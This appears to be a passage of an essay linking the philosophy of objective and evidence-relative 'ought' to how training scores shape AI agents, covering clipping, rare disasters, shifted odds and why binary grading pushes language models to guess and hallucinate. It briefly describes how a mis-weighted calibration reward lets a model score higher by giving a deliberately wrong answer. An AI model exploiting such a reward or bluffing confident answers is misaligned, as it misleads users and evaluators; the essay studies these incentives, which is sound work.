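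This reply fails in the case that started the argument, because the two standards lead Jill to different choices even when she applies them roughly. She will pick B or C if she guesses which drug will actually turn out best, but A if she estimates expected value, since on any plausible estimate certain relief for John is better than an even chance of killing him. Most decisions also don't need all of Feldman's arithmetic. Elizabeth Harman, commenting on his paper, suggested that people can sometimes see which option has the highest expected value without calculating it. Feldman reasonably doubts that anyone but a mathematical savant could do this from a long list of numbers, but Jill has only three drugs to compare.

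Limits on computation raise a deeper problem, since they affect what "the evidence supports" means. Standard probability theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it is already certain of. An agent that met this requirement would be logically omniscient, meaning that it might be ignorant of many facts about the world but would know every logical consequence of the facts it had.

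When only the results of long calculations are hidden, a standard of perfect reasoning gives the same verdicts as the objective standard. In chess, for example, both players can see the whole board, and the position and the rules together settle which moves win with perfect play. Suppose a player needs only a draw to take first prize in a tournament. She has a quiet move that makes a draw almost certain, and two possible sacrifices. One sacrifice wins by force and the other loses, but she has no time to work out which is which. She should play the quiet move. But a perfect reasoner could work out from the same evidence which sacrifice wins, so a judge applying that standard would mark the quiet move as inferior, just as an omniscient judge would.

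### Reasonable agents and rules of thumb

This is why Mason's choice of a reasonable agent over a perfect one matters. Her reasonable agent is rational enough, and good enough at estimating probabilities and seeing what is at stake. She finds full rationality too demanding, and she also suspects that it may not make sense to ask what a perfectly rational agent would do in an ordinary person's situation, since such an agent would never have ended up there. Kiesewetter ties the standard to the individual instead. He takes a person's evidence to be the facts she would take into account if she used her own rational capacities properly. On either account, the chess player is right to play the quiet move.

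The drawback is that the standard is vague about how long a reasonable player should think. A developer would have to choose an amount of computing time for the agent and ask what it could reasonably have worked out within that limit. Wherever the developer sets the limit, some agents will be unable to do what the standard requires of a reasonable one, and they will be in the same position as Jill in Mason's version of Harry's case.

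Rules of thumb are meant for such agents. Mason notes that calculating expected value can defeat its own purpose when it takes too long, and that a simpler method may then deal with uncertainty better. Smith argues for several rules, each suited to agents with a different amount of information, with minimax as one candidate for someone who knows only the worst that could happen. Feldman rejects expected value as a general remedy, but he lists things an agent can sensibly do when it doesn't know what is best. It can ask a good expert if one is available, toss a coin if little is at stake and the options look about equal, or follow conventional morality. It can even calculate expected values if the alternatives are few, the success rates are on record and there is time. No single rule on his list suits every case, so the agent also has to recognize which kind of case it faces.

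### The same choice, the same score

Under the evidence-relative standard, training would give the same score to two agents who made the same choice on the same evidence, whatever happened next. Bart Gruzalski, another defender of expected value whom Feldman cites, describes a driver who overtakes at a dangerous spot without having an accident. Gruzalski says that the driver was lucky but did not act rightly, and an identical driver who met an oncoming truck would have acted no worse. Spelman describes a doctor with the opposite luck, who gives her patient a drug that, on her evidence, is almost sure to cure him and can't harm him, but it kills him. As with Jill, Spelman doesn't think the doctor violated a moral obligation.

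In Jackson's case, suppose two agents each prescribe drug B when their evidence makes it equally likely to cure or kill, and one patient recovers while the other dies. On the values assumed at the start, an amount score gives 10 to the agent whose patient recovers and −100 to the other. A judge who scores by the evidence gives both agents −45, the expected value of B, and gives 4 to any agent that prescribes A. To score this way, the judge must find out what each agent knew.

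Scoring a choice by its expected value on the evidence removes luck in the outcome but leaves room for luck in the reasoning. Feldman imagines a doctor who has been drinking, keeps getting his sums wrong and hands over the first bottle in his drawer, which happens to have the highest expected value on the evidence in his manuals. Another doctor checks his figures twice but prescribes the wrong treatment because a burst of solar radiation makes his calculator malfunction. Feldman argues from these cases that expected value is a poor test of blame. It has a similar defect as a training score, because the careless doctor would get the higher mark. To correct that, the developer would have to score how each doctor reached his decision as well as what he decided.

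## The case for scoring by the facts and choosing by the evidence

A third position in the debate between objectivists and their opponents is that the facts determine how good an act was and the evidence determines which act to choose. Both sides assume instead that one standard must answer every question about an act. On the third view, Jill should prescribe drug A, and this is consistent with the fact that one of the other drugs would have been better for John. Similarly, a developer can have a judge score outcomes by the facts while the agent learns to choose by its evidence. Whether this works depends on the form of the score.

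### Parfit's senses and Sepielli's Dividers

Parfit thought "wrong" has several senses and that we should use all of them. The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates why with the example of someone who throws a baby's candy into the dirt for fun, not knowing the candy is poisoned. The act is selfish but saves the baby's life, so calling it simply "wrong" or "not wrong" leaves something out. Parfit distinguished fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative senses, and added a fourth, in which an act is wrong if the agent believes it is wrong.

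The magazine considers a simpler proposal, with one sense of "wrong" and a choice between taking as given all the facts or only what the agent knows. It rejects this because nobody can say what follows from a few facts alone. For example, a promise may not bind someone who made it under duress, so the fact that she promised doesn't by itself settle what she ought to do. This is less of a problem for expected value, which averages over the ways the rest of the world might be instead of treating the evidence as the only facts there are.

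Parfit also said that we can ignore the fact-relative sense when deciding what to do. Kiesewetter thinks this fits badly with Parfit's view that only facts provide reasons. If the rescuers' evidence gives them no reason to leave both shafts open, why should they care what they ought to do in the evidence-relative sense? It doesn't help to say that they would have reasons if their beliefs were true, because they would also have reasons if a random stranger's beliefs were true, and they can ignore those reasons.

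In *Subjective and Objective Reasons*, Sepielli connects the two by saying that a person subjectively ought to do whatever would be her best attempt at doing what she has objective reason to do. Jill can look for her best attempt at helping John without believing in a second, subjective kind of health, just as an investor can look for her best attempt at making money without believing in a second kind of money.

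Sepielli calls philosophers who ask which standard is correct "Debaters" and those who accept both "Dividers." Debaters can object that Jill seems to need a third "ought" to choose between the other two, since she is certain that she objectively ought not to prescribe A and certain that she subjectively ought to. Sepielli replies that she doesn't need one, because by the time she judges that A is her best try, she has already taken into account that it is certainly not the best drug for John. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher John Broome. A just way of dividing goods among several people may be nobody's first choice, but once we have judged it just, we don't have to settle a further dispute about whose first choice should win.

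Sepielli doesn't dismiss the dispute between Debaters as merely verbal, since the philosophers involved know about that accusation and still think they disagree. He argues, however, that the dispute makes little difference to a person's own choices, because both sides will act on the facts when they are sure of them and on probabilities when they aren't. It could matter for other things, such as whether someone owes an apology for harm she couldn't foresee. But a Divider can ask who should apologize without first deciding which acts were wrong, and Sepielli leaves that question to the rest of ethics. A developer can likewise ask directly how a score will change the agent's later choices.

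### Reasons that have weights

*Ifs and Oughts* reports Gibbard's point that objective verdicts leave out how much better one outcome is than another. *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question* (Dorsey 2012) discusses another of Gibbard's examples, a coin bet that pays $1,000 for heads and costs $800 for tails. A person should decline the bet if losing would leave her destitute and winning would pay for a trip to Las Vegas. An onlooker who knows how the coin will land can say whether the bet is objectively best without knowing what winning or losing would mean for her. Gibbard concludes that nobody can define the subjective "ought" in terms of the objective one.

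Dorsey agrees about "oughts" but not about reasons. Objective reasons have weights, and avoiding destitution is a much weightier reason than going to Las Vegas. He proposes that the weight of a subjective reason depends on the weight the objective reason would have if it were real and on how confident the agent is that it is real. The natural way to combine the two is multiplication. In his version of the driver's case, a pedestrian at the crossing would be a reason of weight 0.8 to slow down, and an empty crossing would be a reason of weight 0.2 to keep going. A driver who is 70 percent confident that the crossing is empty has a reason of weight 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to slow down and one of weight 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to keep going, so she should slow down. At 90 percent confidence, the weights become 0.08 and 0.18, and she may keep her speed.

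Dorsey argues that anyone who believes in both an objective and a subjective "ought" should explain the subjective one in this way, though he doesn't claim to have proved that both exist. He notes that the formula can be made to agree with expected value. The formula's weights must also be correct, whatever the agent believes. John Wilkes Booth may have believed that avenging the South was an overwhelming reason to kill Lincoln, but Dorsey denies that this belief gave Booth any subjective reason to do it. Applied to training, this means combining the judge's values with the probabilities that fit the agent's situation.

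*Can Objectivists Account for Subjective Reasons?* (Wodak 2017) raises a difficulty for theories of this kind. Carla will die painlessly unless she takes a purple pill, which as far as she knows has an even chance of curing her or killing her painfully. In fact it will kill her. Wodak says that she has a subjective reason to take the pill but no objective reason. On many theories, a subjective reason is something the agent believes that would be an objective reason if true. Carla believes only that the pill has an even chance of curing her, not that it will. Her belief is true, but an adviser who knew the facts would give that chance no weight.

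Wodak's objection works against theories that require Carla to believe the reason itself. Dorsey's formula seems to escape it, since it needs only the value a cure would have and her 50 percent confidence in a cure. But the case does show that a single result reveals little. Carla's score alone would record a painful death, and the chance of a cure would show up only in the scores of other patients like her.

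Sepielli also counts Oddie and Menzies among the Dividers. In *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Value* (1992), they keep value objective and guide choice by expected value. Feldman describes utilitarians who similarly keep actual results as the test of a right act and add a decision procedure that uses expected value. He doubts that this answers the complaint that their theory is impractical. But an agent in training doesn't have to calculate expected values, because it can learn from its scores which act does best on average.

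### Why an amount score leads to drug A

Write U(a, s) for the value of act a when the true state of the world is s. In Jill's case there are two states, "B is the cure" and "C is the cure." An omniscient judge knows s and pays the agent U(a, s), which is an amount score. The agent sees only its evidence, e. Over many cases with the same evidence, the average pay for act a is

E[U(a, S) | e] = Σ P(s | e) × U(a, s)

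Here S is the true state, which varies from case to case, and P(s | e) is the proportion of cases with evidence e in which the state is s. The sum over all possible states is the act's expected value given the evidence, which is what an agent should maximize under the evidence-relative standard. As before, this is 4 for drug A and −45 for each of drugs B and C. An agent trained to maximize its score will therefore learn to prescribe A, even though the judge always knows the cure and ignores what the agent knew.

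The argument holds only if the true state affects the agent's choice solely through the evidence. If Jill could prescribe B more often to the patients it cures, the average for B would be higher than −45, but then she would have evidence that she lacks in the example.

The judge doesn't have to be omniscient either. Suppose the judge sees a laboratory test that identifies the cure 80 percent of the time, and scores each prescription by its expected value given the result. If the test indicates B, the score for prescribing B is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If it indicates C, the score for prescribing B is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −78. Jill never sees the test, which indicates each drug half the time, so her average score for prescribing B is again −45. By the law of total expectation, averaging a better-informed person's expectation over the information only they have gives the less-informed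 person's expectation.

This also helps with the chess player from the last section, who has no time to work out which of two sacrifices wins. Suppose a judge gives her 1 if she takes first prize and 0 if she doesn't, and the quiet move secures the prize 98 percent of the time. If she can't tell winning sacrifices from losing ones, her sacrifices will succeed about half the time, so she will average 0.98 with quiet moves and about 0.5 with sacrifices. The developer doesn't have to decide how long a reasonable player would think, because the averages reflect what this player can distinguish. If she later learns to recognize a winning sacrifice, the same score will reward her for playing it.

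### Regret and what it measures

Regret is the machine-learning term for the shortfall described earlier. It averages 6 for drug A and 55 each for drugs B and C, so training an agent to minimize regret also leads it to prescribe A.

The two scores agree even when the best outcome is worth more in one state than in another. Suppose that C, when it is the cure, also clears up John's hay fever and is worth 30 instead of 10. The best available outcome is now worth 10 in half of the cases and 30 in the other half, for an average of 20. The expected values of A, B and C are 4, −45 and −35, and subtracting each from 20 gives average regrets of 16, 65 and 55. The scores agree because the agent's choice doesn't affect the value of the best available outcome. An agent that can destroy its own better options can lower that value, which is why Jill's regret fell when the hospital ran out of both B and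 C, even though this didn't help John.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring it. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy considers agents that can't see what they are supposed to improve, such as a donor in Dominica who will never meet the people her money protects from malaria. Replacing the true reward with the agent's own expectation of it leaves the expected value of every policy unchanged, but it changes the Bayesian regret, which compares the agent with a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. After the replacement, the reference agent still knows how the environment behaves, but its rewards are calculated as though it didn't.

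When the judge scores drugs by their true values, a physician who knows the cure gets 10 and Jill gets 4 by prescribing drug A, so her regret is 6. If the judge uses expected values instead, drug A always scores 4 and drugs B and C always score −45, even when the physician knows which one is the cure. The highest possible score is then 4, so Jill's regret falls to 0 and the regret for choosing B falls from 55 to 49. She should still prescribe A, but the scores no longer reflect the 6 points that better information was worth. A developer would want to know that value when deciding whether to pay for a test that identifies the cure.

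Training can't always remove this regret. In Kosoy's example, one of two actions earns the reward, and the agent can never observe anything that shows which. If the two are equally likely, an agent that can't see its reward will be right half the time however long it practices. A judge who reports the scores during training solves this problem if the same action is rewarded every time. The scores don't help if the rewarded action changes from case to case without any visible sign, as the cure does in Jill's case.

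### An overseer who sees the world

The judge in the derivation above sees what happens to the patient. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks what changes if the judge sees only the act. In his model, an agent tries to maximize its score from an overseer, which scores each act by the expected value of its results, using the act and its observations of the world. The agent and the overseer may calculate expected value differently, and Oesterheld works out whose calculation determines the agent's behavior.

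He uses Newcomb's problem, where two ways of calculating an option's value give different answers. A clear box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor, who is right 90 percent of the time, expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence about the prediction, so taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can cause. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

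If the overseer sees how much money the agent ends up with, it scores the agent on that amount, and the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. An evidential agent then takes one box even if the overseer is a causal theorist. But if the winnings go into an investment the overseer can't observe, the overseer has to estimate them from the choice alone, and an agent that wants a high score has to choose whatever the overseer's calculation favors. Oesterheld proves both results by checking every combination of the two theories, and most steps use the law of total expectation.

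Oesterheld's model covers decision theories, but a similar division applies to beliefs about drugs. Suppose a judge sees only Jill's prescriptions and wrongly believes that B cures 98 percent of patients like John. The judge scores B at 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8 and A at 4, so the agent learns to prescribe B and kills half its patients. If a judge with the same false belief waits to see each patient's outcome, B's scores will average −45 and the agent will learn to prescribe A.

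Oesterheld also assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Without that assumption, a judge who sees only the act can punish good decisions. If Jill has a blood test showing that B is the cure and the judge hasn't seen it, the judge will give B a score of −45 and A a score of 4, and Jill will learn to ignore the test. A judge who sees the patient recover will give B a score of 10.

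On the other hand, Oesterheld notes that a developer may want the overseer's judgment to govern, in which case the overseer has to score the act before learning more about the world. He says that this makes the score less accurate and may slow learning. That is right if the overseer's estimates are rough, but an overseer who knew the exact odds could speed up learning by scoring B at −45 every time, instead of 10 for half the patients and −100 for the rest. In practice, the choice depends on whether the developer trusts the overseer's estimates more than the record of what happened.

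### Clipping

The derivation requires the score to be the actual value of the outcome or strictly proportional to it. Developers sometimes clip scores, capping extreme values so that one very large number doesn't disrupt training. If the minimum score is −1, Jill's results become the following.

| Jill prescribes | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Average recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
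| Drug B | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Drug C | −1 | 10 | 4.5 |

The agent now learns to gamble with its patients' lives, even though the judge knew every fact and reported nothing false. At even odds, this happens whenever the recorded value of a death is above −2.

Milder clipping is harder to notice. With a floor of −20, drug B averages −5 at even odds, so the agent still prescribes A in Jackson's case, and a developer who tested it only at even odds would find nothing wrong. But the agent will switch to B once it is more than 80 percent sure that B is the cure, whereas without clipping it would switch only when almost 95 percent sure. At 85 percent, B has a true expected value of 8.5 − 15 = −6.5, while its recorded average is 8.5 − 3 = 5.5.

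Clipping the top of the scale as well creates a different problem. If every score must lie between −1 and 1, relief and a cure both score 1. Drug A then beats a gamble at even odds, but an agent that knows B is the cure has no reason to prefer B to A.

Shrinking the whole scale is safer than squeezing only the extremes. Squeezing the extremes can change the order of the acts, because the choice between a safe option and a gamble depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Dividing every score by 100 turns 10, 4 and −100 into 0.1, 0.04 and −1, and the acts keep their order whatever the odds. Adding the same constant to every score also preserves the order.

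### Rare disasters

The derivation uses a long-run average, but training is finite. Suppose a new drug cures 94 percent of patients and kills 6 percent. Its expected value is 9.4 − 6 = 3.4, slightly below drug A's. But in about 29 percent of batches of 20 patients (0.94²⁰), everyone survives and the drug appears to be worth 10.

The new drug still looks better than A after one death in a batch of 20, because nineteen cures and one death come to 90 points, or 4.5 per patient. About 37 percent of batches have exactly one death. Counting the batches with none, the new drug looks better than A in roughly two-thirds of batches of 20. Even in batches of 1,000, it would look better nearly a quarter of the time. The gap between the two drugs is only 0.6 points per patient, and it takes about 7,600 patients before that gap is twice the typical error in the new drug's average.

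A stricter judge wouldn't solve this. Scoring a death at −1,000,000 would make the new drug look terrible after the first death, but 29 percent of batches would still contain no deaths, and in those the drug would appear to be worth 10. A judge who knew that the death rate was 6 percent could score every use of the drug at 3.4 and avoid the problem. This is an advantage of scoring by expected value, but somebody has to know the rate already.

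Further training will tend to correct the agent's mistake, since an agent that keeps prescribing the drug will eventually see it kill patients. In a simulation, this does little harm. The danger is that the developer will stop training after a lucky run and put the agent to work on real patients.

### Shifted odds

An agent trained on an amount score learns the odds in training, which may differ from the odds in use. Suppose Jill trains at a hospital where, among patients she can't tell apart, drug B cures 97 percent. Prescribing B earns an average of 9.7 − 3 = 6.7 there, so she learns to prescribe it, which is the right choice at that hospital. If she moves to a hospital where the odds are even, the same policy earns an average of −45. She observes the same things about each patient as before, and the judge's scores were correct throughout.

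Under the evidence-relative standard, it matters whether she had any sign of the move. If she knew that the new hospital treated a different population, her evidence no longer supported B, and she should have gone back to A. But training at a single hospital gave her no reason to consider which hospital she was in. If she had no sign of the move, prescribing B was reasonable on her evidence, and the fault lay with the developer who chose the training cases.

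Developers can also change the odds on purpose, for example by including more rare disasters in training. Suppose a drug kills 1 percent of patients and cures the rest, which makes it worth 9.9 − 1 = 8.9. If the developer adds deaths to the training set until they make up 10 percent of cases, the drug's average value there is 9 − 10 = −1, and the agent learns to reject a drug that is much better than A.

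The developer can correct for this by weighting the scores. Deaths are ten times as common in training as in use, so each one counts for a tenth of its score. Cures are slightly less common in training, at 90 percent instead of 99, so each counts for 1.1 times its score. The average is then 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.9, which is the correct average for use. The agent sees plenty of deaths in training and still learns the right value, but the developer has to know the real odds to choose the weights.

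### Luck in single scores

Even with the right odds and an unclipped scale, a single amount score mostly reflects luck. If one agent prescribes A to a patient and another gambles on B, the gamble gets the higher score half the time. When it does, a training algorithm that makes high-scoring acts more likely will push the agent toward B, and only averaging over many patients corrects this.

A developer can subtract an expected score to remove the noise that has nothing to do with the drugs. Suppose the judge scores John's overall health, which adds 1,000 points to every outcome. The agent starts by choosing drugs at random, and in its first 12 cases it prescribes A twice, B six times and C four times. Half of the patients on B and half of those on C recover. A simple algorithm adds up the scores for each drug and shifts the agent toward the drugs with the largest totals.

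| Drug | Times prescribed | Total score | Total after subtracting the expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2,008 | 65 |
| B | 6 | 5,730 | −98 |
| C | 4 | 3,820 | −65 |

The raw totals push the agent toward B, mainly because it tried B most often. An agent choosing at random can expect a score of about 971 per patient. Subtracting that from each score leaves A about 33 points above expectation each time, and B and C an average of 16 points below, so the agent shifts toward A. With enough patients, the raw scores would have led to the same policy, because subtracting the same number whichever drug the agent chose doesn't change the differences between the drugs. The subtraction only reduces the number of patients needed to detect those differences.

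A judge who knows more than the agent can remove more of the noise. If some patients are sicker in a way Jill can't see, and all their outcomes are 50 points lower, the judge can add those 50 points back before scoring her. She still doesn't learn which patients are sicker, but she no longer gets a low score for happening to treat one of them.

Neither adjustment removes the luck of the gamble itself, since the agent still scores 110 points more when B cures a patient than when the patient dies from it. Going further and subtracting the expected score of the drug the agent chose would be a mistake, because all three drugs would then have the same average score and the agent would have no reason to stop gambling. Drug A would always score 4 − 4 = 0, and drug B would score 55 after a cure and −55 after a death, which also averages 0.

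## Scores that say only right or wrong

An amount score leads an agent in Jill's position to choose drug A because each drug's scores average out to its expected value. A drug's verdict scores instead average out to the chance that it is the best one. Suppose the judge gives 1 for the objectively best act and 0 for any other. Drug A is never the best of the three, so it always scores 0. Drugs B and C are each the best half the time, so they average 0.5. An agent trained on these scores will learn to choose B or C, and about half its patients will die. This happens even though the judge knows all the facts and marks every case correctly, and further training only makes the agent choose B or C more consistently.

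Suppose Jill has some evidence about the drugs, so that B has a probability p of being the cure. As before, an amount score favors B over A only when p is above about 0.945. The verdict score for B averages p, which beats A's 0 whenever p is above 0. An agent trained on the verdict score will therefore pick whichever of B and C is more likely to be the cure, and never A. Assigning a worse value to death would raise the amount score's threshold but leave the verdict score's threshold at 0.

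The verdict also depends on which other drugs are available. If the hospital runs out of drug C, then A becomes the best act available whenever B would kill the patient. A's verdict score now averages 1 − p and B's still averages p, so the agent prescribes A until B is more than 50 percent likely to be the cure, even though A and B themselves haven't changed. The amount score's threshold is 0.945 with or without C.

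*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, written by Knoks and Slavkovik for designers of artificial moral agents, lists several differences between good and bad and right and wrong, drawn from the philosopher Selim Berker. One is that only good and bad come in degrees. Another is that an outcome can be neither good nor bad, but every act is either right or wrong. Prescribing A and prescribing the fatal drug are both objectively wrong, so a verdict score gives both 0, although A brings the patient relief and the fatal drug kills. Graham would object that some wrongs are much graver than others. But a judge who reported how grave each wrong was would be giving more than a verdict.

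### Knowing part of the verdict

An agent that can't predict the judge's whole verdict might try to follow the part it can predict. In the miners case, the rescuers know that a fully informed judge would have them block a shaft, but not which one. As shown earlier, they shouldn't block one on a guess.

Muñoz and Spencer call this the new miners puzzle. The old puzzle showed only that an agent should sometimes do what it knows to be objectively wrong. The new one is a counterexample to the more modest principle that if you know you objectively ought to do something, you also ought to do it in the sense that guides choice under uncertainty. They call this principle Positive Link. Sepielli defends the idea behind it by arguing that a person who is sure what she objectively ought to do has no further question to ask. That is plausible for a specific act, such as blocking shaft A, but the rescuers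 know only that they ought to block a shaft. There is a good way and a disastrous way to do that, and they can't tell which is which.

Philosophers who reject the step from "block the right shaft" to "block a shaft" often cite the case of Professor Procrastinate. He ought to accept an invitation to review a book and write the review, but arguably he ought not to accept, because he would never write it. Muñoz and Spencer answer that the professor's general choice, to accept, would lead to a bad specific one, to accept and not write. The rescuers would not have this problem if they knew all the facts, and the objective standard concerns what they should do in that case.

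Partial knowledge of the verdict can still be useful. In another of Muñoz and Spencer's cases, an avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in one of two caves, and the two caves are equally likely. A rescue team that tries the wrong cave first will arrive too late to save 50 of them. Ten more will die on the way down unless the team brings snowmobiles.

| The team | Saved if it tries the right cave first | Saved if it tries the wrong cave first |
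|---|---|---|
| Brings snowmobiles | 100 | 50 |
| Leaves them behind | 90 | 40 |

The leader doesn't know which cave to try but knows that a fully informed judge would send snowmobiles, and the leader should send them. This case differs from the miners case because snowmobiles save ten more people whichever cave the team tries, while blocking a shaft saves either one more miner or nine fewer. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that objective value is what deserves to guide us, and that objective "oughts" only seem authoritative because they often track it. This is a good reason to prefer amount scores, since they give the value itself.

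Muñoz and Spencer aren't writing about training, but their puzzle applies directly to scoring with a rubric, which awards points for separate features of a good answer. Suppose a developer gives the rescuers one point for blocking a shaft and another for blocking the correct one. Blocking neither shaft earns nothing. Guessing always earns the first point and has a 50% chance of earning the second, so it averages 1.5 points. It would average 0.5 if the developer gave only one point, for blocking the correct shaft. Partial credit for blocking a shaft therefore makes guessing more attractive, though a point for sending snowmobiles would do no harm.

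Even that kind of point can go wrong, as Muñoz and Spencer show in a note. Suppose the leader has chosen the empty cave 90 percent of the time when sending snowmobiles and 50 percent of the time otherwise. Sending them then saves an average of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 climbers, while leaving them behind saves 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65. Snowmobiles still help at either cave, but a leader with this habit shouldn't send them. Scoring only the number of survivors would account for the habit even if the developer didn't know about it.

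### Why guessing pays

For a language model, saying "I don't know" is a safe option much like drug A. If the question has an answer, "I don't know" is never the best possible reply, but it avoids a confident falsehood. The comparison fails when a question has no answer the model could find. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) gives the example of asking a model for the current time in a particular village when it has no access to a clock. Declining is then the correct reply, and even a verdict score could mark it as right.

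Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that common ways of grading models encourage them to guess. They asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A model first learns by predicting text, and some facts appear in that text too rarely to learn. By their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to make up at least a fifth of birthdays after this first stage. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but the grading discourages this.

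Under binary grading, a correct answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0. Whatever the model believes, at least one answer has some chance of being correct, so its expected score is above 0. Guessing someone's birthday at random, for example, has an expected score of 1/365. Declining to answer is therefore never the best choice, and a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. This is the same result as Jill's, and it follows from the missing neutral state that Knoks and Slavkovik describe, because a grader with only two marks has to count "I don't know" as a failure.

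Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten popular evaluations, including tests of graduate-level science, mathematics and software repair, and found that nine used binary grading with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, scores responses from 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. The sample is small, though the evaluations are influential.

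Although a model doesn't learn from taking a test, developers choose data, methods and models partly by test results, and many also train directly on the same kind of score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards an answer only for being correct. Human ratings have a related problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model, a program that learns to predict their ratings, learns the same preference. A model can also lose its uncertainty by copying a better-informed teacher.

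### Stating the price of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − t(1 − p), which simplifies to p − t. Since 1 − t is positive, answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent and 9 points for 90 percent. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 75 percent threshold, which is a slip.)

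Jill's values fit the same formula. Compared with relief, a cure gains 6 points and a death loses 104. Dividing by 6 makes the cure worth 1, relief 0 and death about −17.3, the penalty for a threshold of 94.5 percent. Adding an error penalty therefore turns the verdict into an amount score with three possible amounts. Ravikumar gives the general rule, which he traces to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The threshold is the gap between the scores for abstaining and being wrong, divided by the gap between the scores for being right and being wrong.

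Ranking the three outcomes doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's guidance for its models only ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking omits how much better one outcome is than another, which is the gap Gibbard identified in objective verdicts. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 and scores of 1, 0 and −9 both fit the ranking, but a model that is 70 percent sure should answer under the first set and abstain under the second.

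Ideally, the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does, but that harm varies from one use to another. A made-up acronym usually matters less than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the grader to state the penalty openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A model given the penalty can guess in a quiz and hold back when the stakes are high. If the grader hides the penalty, a model suited to one penalty will generally guess too often or too rarely under another.

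The 2026 paper tested the effect of stating the penalty on four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It also tested a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the penalty stated, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. At a penalty of zero, however, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result is for a different method.

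The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that the model was right on fewer than 75 percent of the questions it answered, even though its instructions set 75 percent as the threshold for answering.

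Ravikumar found the same thing when he applied penalties to SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy, at 38.2 percent, but it got 60.8 percent wrong. With a penalty of 1, it scored −22.6 and ranked sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model that attempted only a quarter of the questions. All eight models scored below zero, so a program that never answered would rank first. Ravikumar acknowledges that such a ranking is a poor measure of ability, and suggests publishing scores at many thresholds. A model scores above zero when its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above the threshold, so readers could see the penalty at which each model stops being useful.

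Some test designers have begun to change their scoring. Ravikumar reports that AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark, subtracts as much for an error as it adds for a correct answer, and that only three of the 36 models in its first results scored above zero. The FACTS leaderboard, also from 2025, reports both how accurate models are and how often they hedge.

Ravikumar accepts the objection that developers have already made models more willing to admit ignorance without waiting for new benchmarks. But he cites a study of two pairs of models in which extra training for reasoning made abstention 24 percent worse on average across 20 datasets. Two pairs is thin evidence for a general trend, though it does suggest that one stage of training can undo the effects of another. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that false answers aren't inevitable, because a model can always abstain. That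 is true, but the threshold calculation assumes that the model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right.

### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues train a model to give an answer and a confidence q, between 0 and 1, that the answer is correct. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward is c − (q − c)², which is the usual right-or-wrong score minus a penalty known as the Brier score. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

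A model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting p, its true chance of being correct. If it reports q, its expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is smallest, at zero, when q equals p. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0 before the penalty is subtracted, an honest model's expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

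This second property is easy to lose. If the developer doubles the weight of the Brier penalty, an honest model's expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. The model could then score higher by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0, since that always scores 0. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, another common measure of honest confidence, fails for a similar reason. If a natural-log score replaces the Brier score in their formula, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the attempt has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right.

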